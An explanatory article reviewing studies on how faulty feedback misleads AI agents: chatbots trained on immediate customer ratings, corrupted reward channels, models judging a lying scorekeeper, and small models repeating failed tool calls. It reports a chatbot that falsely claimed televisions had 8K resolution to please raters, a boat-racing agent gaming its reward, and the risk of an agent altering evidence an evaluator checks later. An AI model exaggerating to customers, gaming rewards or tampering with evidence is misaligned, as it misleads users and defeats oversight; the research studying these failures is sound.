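
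The main experiment used a shopping chatbot. The chatbot saw a table with the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The true value of the conversation was

- 0 if the customer bought nothing,
- −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet their requirement,
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid, if they bought a suitable one.

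A customer who paid $800 when a suitable television was available for $600 would therefore score 0.75.

A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, 11,000 for each type of task. It gave its preference either right after the conversation or after learning whether the product met the requirement. Small chatbots trained on the immediate preferences earned steadily higher satisfaction, but the true value of their advice fell below zero. One of them claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained on the later preferences correctly said that none did.

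Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each one:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The difference also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

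Simulated outcomes can also remove a chatbot's incentive to exaggerate. The chatbot can gain from making a customer too optimistic only if the optimism affects the rating. If the simulation works out what happens after a purchase without using the chatbot's claims, exaggerating can't improve the result. Errors in the simulation can still mislead training, but they don't reward the chatbot for lying to the customer.

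Hindsight was unusually easy in the experiment because a table contained the right answer and whether the purchase was a mistake depended on a single fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that depend on many later steps. Hindsight also works best when the agent can't change the evidence. A chatbot can't alter a television's resolution after the sale, but an agent with access to a computer may be able to change what the evaluator finds there a month later.

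## When the agent cannot see the true state

A faulty reward can mislead an agent much as a clean log can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a game has two buttons, M and W. In each round exactly one of them is worth a point, and the player learns the result only from a scorekeeper. For four rounds the scorekeeper reports a point for M and nothing for W, and then the reports flip.

Either the buttons have swapped values or the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, used this puzzle to test whether language models can tell a change in the world from a broken measurement. Both explanations predict the same reports:

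| Round | Button | Report | Real result if the buttons swapped | Real result if the scorekeeper is lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | M | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | W | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any later round | M | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any later round | W | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Playing longer doesn't show which explanation is true, because every new report fits both. If the buttons swapped, the player should press W, but if the scorekeeper is lying, the player should stay with M.

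### Why more rewards can't settle it

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied the general problem. One of their examples is a boat-racing agent that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. Another is a hypothetical cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. For each state s, they distinguish the true reward R(s), between 0 and 1, from the observed reward

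R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

where C_s is whatever the faulty channel does to the reward in that state. The agent sees only R̂.

The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward is 1 − R(s), and the channel reverses it before applying C_s. The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. But its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per round, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

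In the puzzle, an agent that presses W for the next ten rounds earns 10 points if the buttons swapped and 0 if the scorekeeper is lying. An agent that tosses a coin averages 5 points either way, and no strategy can guarantee a higher average.

Everitt and colleagues state the theorem in terms of regret, the gap between the reward an agent received and the reward the best strategy for that world would have received. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The theorem limits only what an agent can guarantee. An agent with good reason to think that the rewards it observes are rarely corrupted can expect to do better than choosing at random, but only by relying on that assumption.

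Even under the assumptions that the environment was easy and only a limited number of states had corrupt rewards, agents that tried to work out the true reward could suffer almost the maximum regret.

Everitt and colleagues mainly propose giving the agent richer data, meaning information about the reward that doesn't come through the same faulty channel. A supervisor's separate ratings, or stories about what people value, could teach the cleaning robot that nobody wants it to stand in the shower. They also suggest making the agent choose somewhat at random among high-reward options instead of always taking the highest. This limits the damage if states with truly high rewards greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

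### One verified result

Nik Khah gave language models the simplest form of richer data, a single line showing an independent record of one round's true reward next to the reward the scorekeeper had reported. Under the rules in the prompt, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so this line is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is lying or the buttons have swapped. If the true reward in round 5 was 0 and the scorekeeper reported 0, the scorekeeper is honest and the buttons must have swapped.

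The models had to say whether the scorekeeper was honest or lying by answering with one letter, without written reasoning. Nik Khah used 64 versions of the game in four styles of wording, or 256 prompts for each of four situations. The table gives the share of correct answers with the record in the prompt:

| What happened after round 4 | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
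| No swap, honest scorekeeper | 84.4% | 61.7% | 74.2% |
| Swap, honest scorekeeper | 75.8% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| No swap, lying scorekeeper | 93.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Swap, lying scorekeeper | 93.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

The larger Qwen model identified every dishonest scorekeeper, but it also accused an honest one 38% of the time when the reports never flipped and the record matched them. When the prompt stated what had happened, the model answered correctly every time, so misreading the question does not explain its false accusations.

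The second row is harder to interpret. With a swap and an honest scorekeeper, the two largest models made mistakes even when the prompt contained the answer, and Llama was right only 74% of the time. Some of their errors in that row therefore came from misreading the prompt. Under the strictest interpretation of the rules Nik Khah set in advance, the result holds for the two Qwen models but not for Llama.

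Details with no bearing on the answer changed how often the models correctly judged an honest scorekeeper to be honest. For the Qwen models, showing a record of round 6 instead of round 5 lowered accuracy by 24 to 35 percentage points. For Llama, accuracy varied by 21 to 32 points depending on which letter stood for "honest". Neither detail changed accuracy on a lying scorekeeper by more than 3.5 points. Llama's accuracy also fell from 96% to 71% when a prompt that already said the scorekeeper was honest also included a record confirming it.

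False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose a company asks such a model to check 100 sensors, 5 of them broken, and it makes errors at the same rates as the larger Qwen model did when no swap had occurred. It would flag all 5 broken sensors and about 36 of the 95 working ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

Even when the models correctly identified a lying scorekeeper, they usually failed to use that knowledge. Later in the game, the scorekeeper reported results for a new pair of buttons, and a separate prompt asked which button won. A player who knows that the scorekeeper is lying should pick the one reported as losing. In games where they had correctly identified a liar, the Qwen models picked the right button 12% to 20% of the time, and Llama did so 37% to 44% of the time. When the prompt stated whether the scorekeeper was lying, the models answered this question correctly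 about 99% of the time.

That gap may partly come from the one-letter format. To pick the right button, a model has to judge whether the scorekeeper is honest and reverse the report if it isn't, in a single step. Nik Khah acknowledges that models might recognize honest scorekeepers more often if they could reason in writing. All three models also date from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about current agents.

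### Learning to keep track of a hidden state

The player in the puzzle lacks information until the record arrives, whereas the agents in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) see everything they need but have to learn to keep track of it.

Each task is a hidden automaton, a small machine that moves from state to state as it reads symbols. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the machine's state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the environment draws the others at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It receives a single reward at the end, 1 if the number of 1s is even and 0 otherwise.

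An agent that knows the state needs only the last symbol. If it gets to choose that symbol, it can always make the count even, and if not, its chance is one half. The best possible success rate is therefore

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Allchin scored each agent's success rate as a percentage of the best possible rate. Random play succeeds half the time, so it scores 67%. A second test checked whether a simple classifier could identify the true state from the network's internal activity. This type of network can track the states, since it learned to do so perfectly when trained directly on them.

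The goal of a second task is to produce a binary number divisible by three. The table shows the results for two learning algorithms, averaged over five runs. The state columns give the classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state, in percentage points.

| Training | Parity, share of best reward | Parity, state | Divisible by three, share of best reward | Divisible by three, state |
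|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 67% | – | 48% | – |
| Weaker algorithm (A2C) | 66% | +1 | 51% | +2 |
| Stronger algorithm (PPO) | 79% | +13 | 96% | +34 |

With the stronger algorithm, the agent learned the state from the final reward alone on the divisibility task, and partly learned it on the parity task. With the weaker algorithm, five times as much training also raised the agent's reward on divisibility to 95% of the best reward, but its performance on parity stayed at the level of random play.

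The final reward probably contains too little information about early choices. On parity, a single random symbol makes an even and an odd count equally likely, so an early choice affects the outcome only if the agent controls every later step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't yet react to later symbols, and Allchin presents it as a candidate explanation rather than a proof. When the agent received a reward at each step for improving its chance of success, the state became readable on both tasks. But computing that reward requires knowing the hidden state, so it isn't available for most real tasks.

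### A warning sign before training

In the parity task, a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. Two different states therefore remain different after the same symbol, so the effect of earlier symbols is never lost. Allchin calls a machine with this property a permutation automaton. If the reward instead depends only on whether the last symbol is 0, the agent can forget everything before that symbol.

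A developer who knows the machine's rules can check for this property before any training. Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained agents on them with the stronger algorithm. On 86 of the 103 permutation automata, the classifier recovered less than half of the state information available beyond guessing. The same happened on 20 of the 50 other automata, so the absence of this property offers limited reassurance.

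Agents rarely found shortcuts that earned a high reward without learning the state. They failed to learn it on 106 automata and earned at least 85% of the best possible reward on only two of those, with a median of 48%. A low reward therefore usually meant that something was wrong, but the reward alone can't distinguish between two different faults, and neither could the failed drift alarm that Reddy M and Karmakar tried. On one task, which required the sequence to end in 1000, agents earned only 41% of the best reward although the classifier could read the state. On a barcode checksum, the reward was also poor, but the classifier couldn't read the state.

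A shortcut can still earn a high reward on some tasks. In a preliminary test with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the agent had to track a number's remainder after division by seven. On the short sequences used, an agent that remembers only the last four symbols can earn 96% of the best reward. Five of the six training runs reached about the maximum reward, but none stayed there. Four collapsed to below random play, even though the classifier could still recover the state from collapsed versions of the model.

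The warning sign may not apply to much everyday work. Allchin also derived automata from seven logs of real processes, such as loan applications, hospital billing and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven. But these automata simplify the processes, and five have only two states.

More informative observations helped on a harder counting task, in which the agent had to track a remainder after division by five. When Allchin added a channel that revealed the true state 10% of the time and otherwise showed a random symbol, the average reward rose from 50% to 90% of the maximum. The true gain may be smaller, since another set of five runs without the channel averaged 72%.

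### Repeating a call that just failed

When an agent's command fails, the software around it usually adds the command and the error message to the transcript, then asks the model to continue. The error message is accurate, and the model should use it to try something else. But Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that six small language models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) became more likely to repeat the failed call.

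Gumaan altered correct tool calls so that each contained an error, such as "find_contacts" instead of "find_contact". The models then assigned probabilities to four possible calls, before and after the transcript recorded the failure. On average, the failed call's share of the total probability rose from 6% to 54%. If the models always wrote the most probable next word, they would have produced the failed call word for word in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

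To find out why, Gumaan also tested a neutral response, "Call recorded", which doesn't mention success or failure. With p for the probability of writing the failed call, the total change splits into two parts:

log p(after failure) − log p(before) = [log p(after neutral) − log p(before)] + [log p(after failure) − log p(after neutral)]

The first bracket measures the effect of having the call in the transcript, and the second measures the effect of learning that it failed. The first accounted for 83% of the change, so the models were mostly copying. In a second test, on repairing programs, real error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the effect of copying was much larger.

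Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks with different ways of handling failures:

| After a failed call | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure exactly | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Show the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the error | 16% | 33% |
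| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Show both, but block the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed attempt made the agent repeat it far more often. The model always chose its most probable next word, so with no trace of the failure, it faced the same situation and usually made the same choice. Blocking the repeated call nearly stopped the loops but didn't help the agent solve more tasks. In one task, the model kept making the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added. Telling the agent not to repeat calls was the only change that helped it solve more tasks, although the drop in repetition could be due to chance.

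The later *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) narrows this result considerably. It tested eight small models on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. On average, the record of an illegal move made a model more likely to repeat it, but the record of a legal but losing move did not. The effect was clear in only four of the eight models, and one, Llama-3.2-1B, became less likely to repeat failed moves.

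After a failure, moves the model would not have chosen became more likely, and those it was about to choose became less likely. This helps to explain the large effect in the first study, where none of the models would have chosen the faulty calls beforehand. The models would still have repeated 38% of the moves that became less likely. Both studies tested models much smaller than the best current agents.

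### Which failures more outcomes would cure

Suppose an agent keeps approving backups that nobody can restore. A developer could first show a system administrator everything the agent saw. If the administrator can't tell good backups from bad ones either, the agent lacks information. A test restore would supply that information, but more log entries ending in "success" would not, just as more rounds of the button game don't identify the liar.

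If the administrator can tell which backups are bad, the developer could train a copy of the agent directly on the right answers. If the copy learns to recognize bad backups, the agent was capable of learning this but didn't learn it from its reward. Training on more outcomes may fix this failure, as it did on the divisibility task but not on the parity task. If it doesn't, rewarding intermediate steps or giving the agent more informative observations may work better than collecting more final results.

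The agent may also recognize a bad backup when asked and approve it anyway, like the models that identified a liar and then followed the liar's report. Adding more outcomes to the transcript doesn't reliably make an agent act on what it knows. In Gumaan's first study, a second record of the same failed call made the models even more likely to repeat the call.

Training on the outcomes could still help, because a repeated failure would earn a low reward and become less probable. The closest evidence comes from the study of games, in which Gumaan followed a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, through its stages of training. The model already tended to repeat failed moves before it learned to follow instructions, and training on preferences between pairs of answers removed most of that tendency. Gumaan also planned to test whether reinforcement learning on the games themselves would remove it,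 but could not run the experiment.
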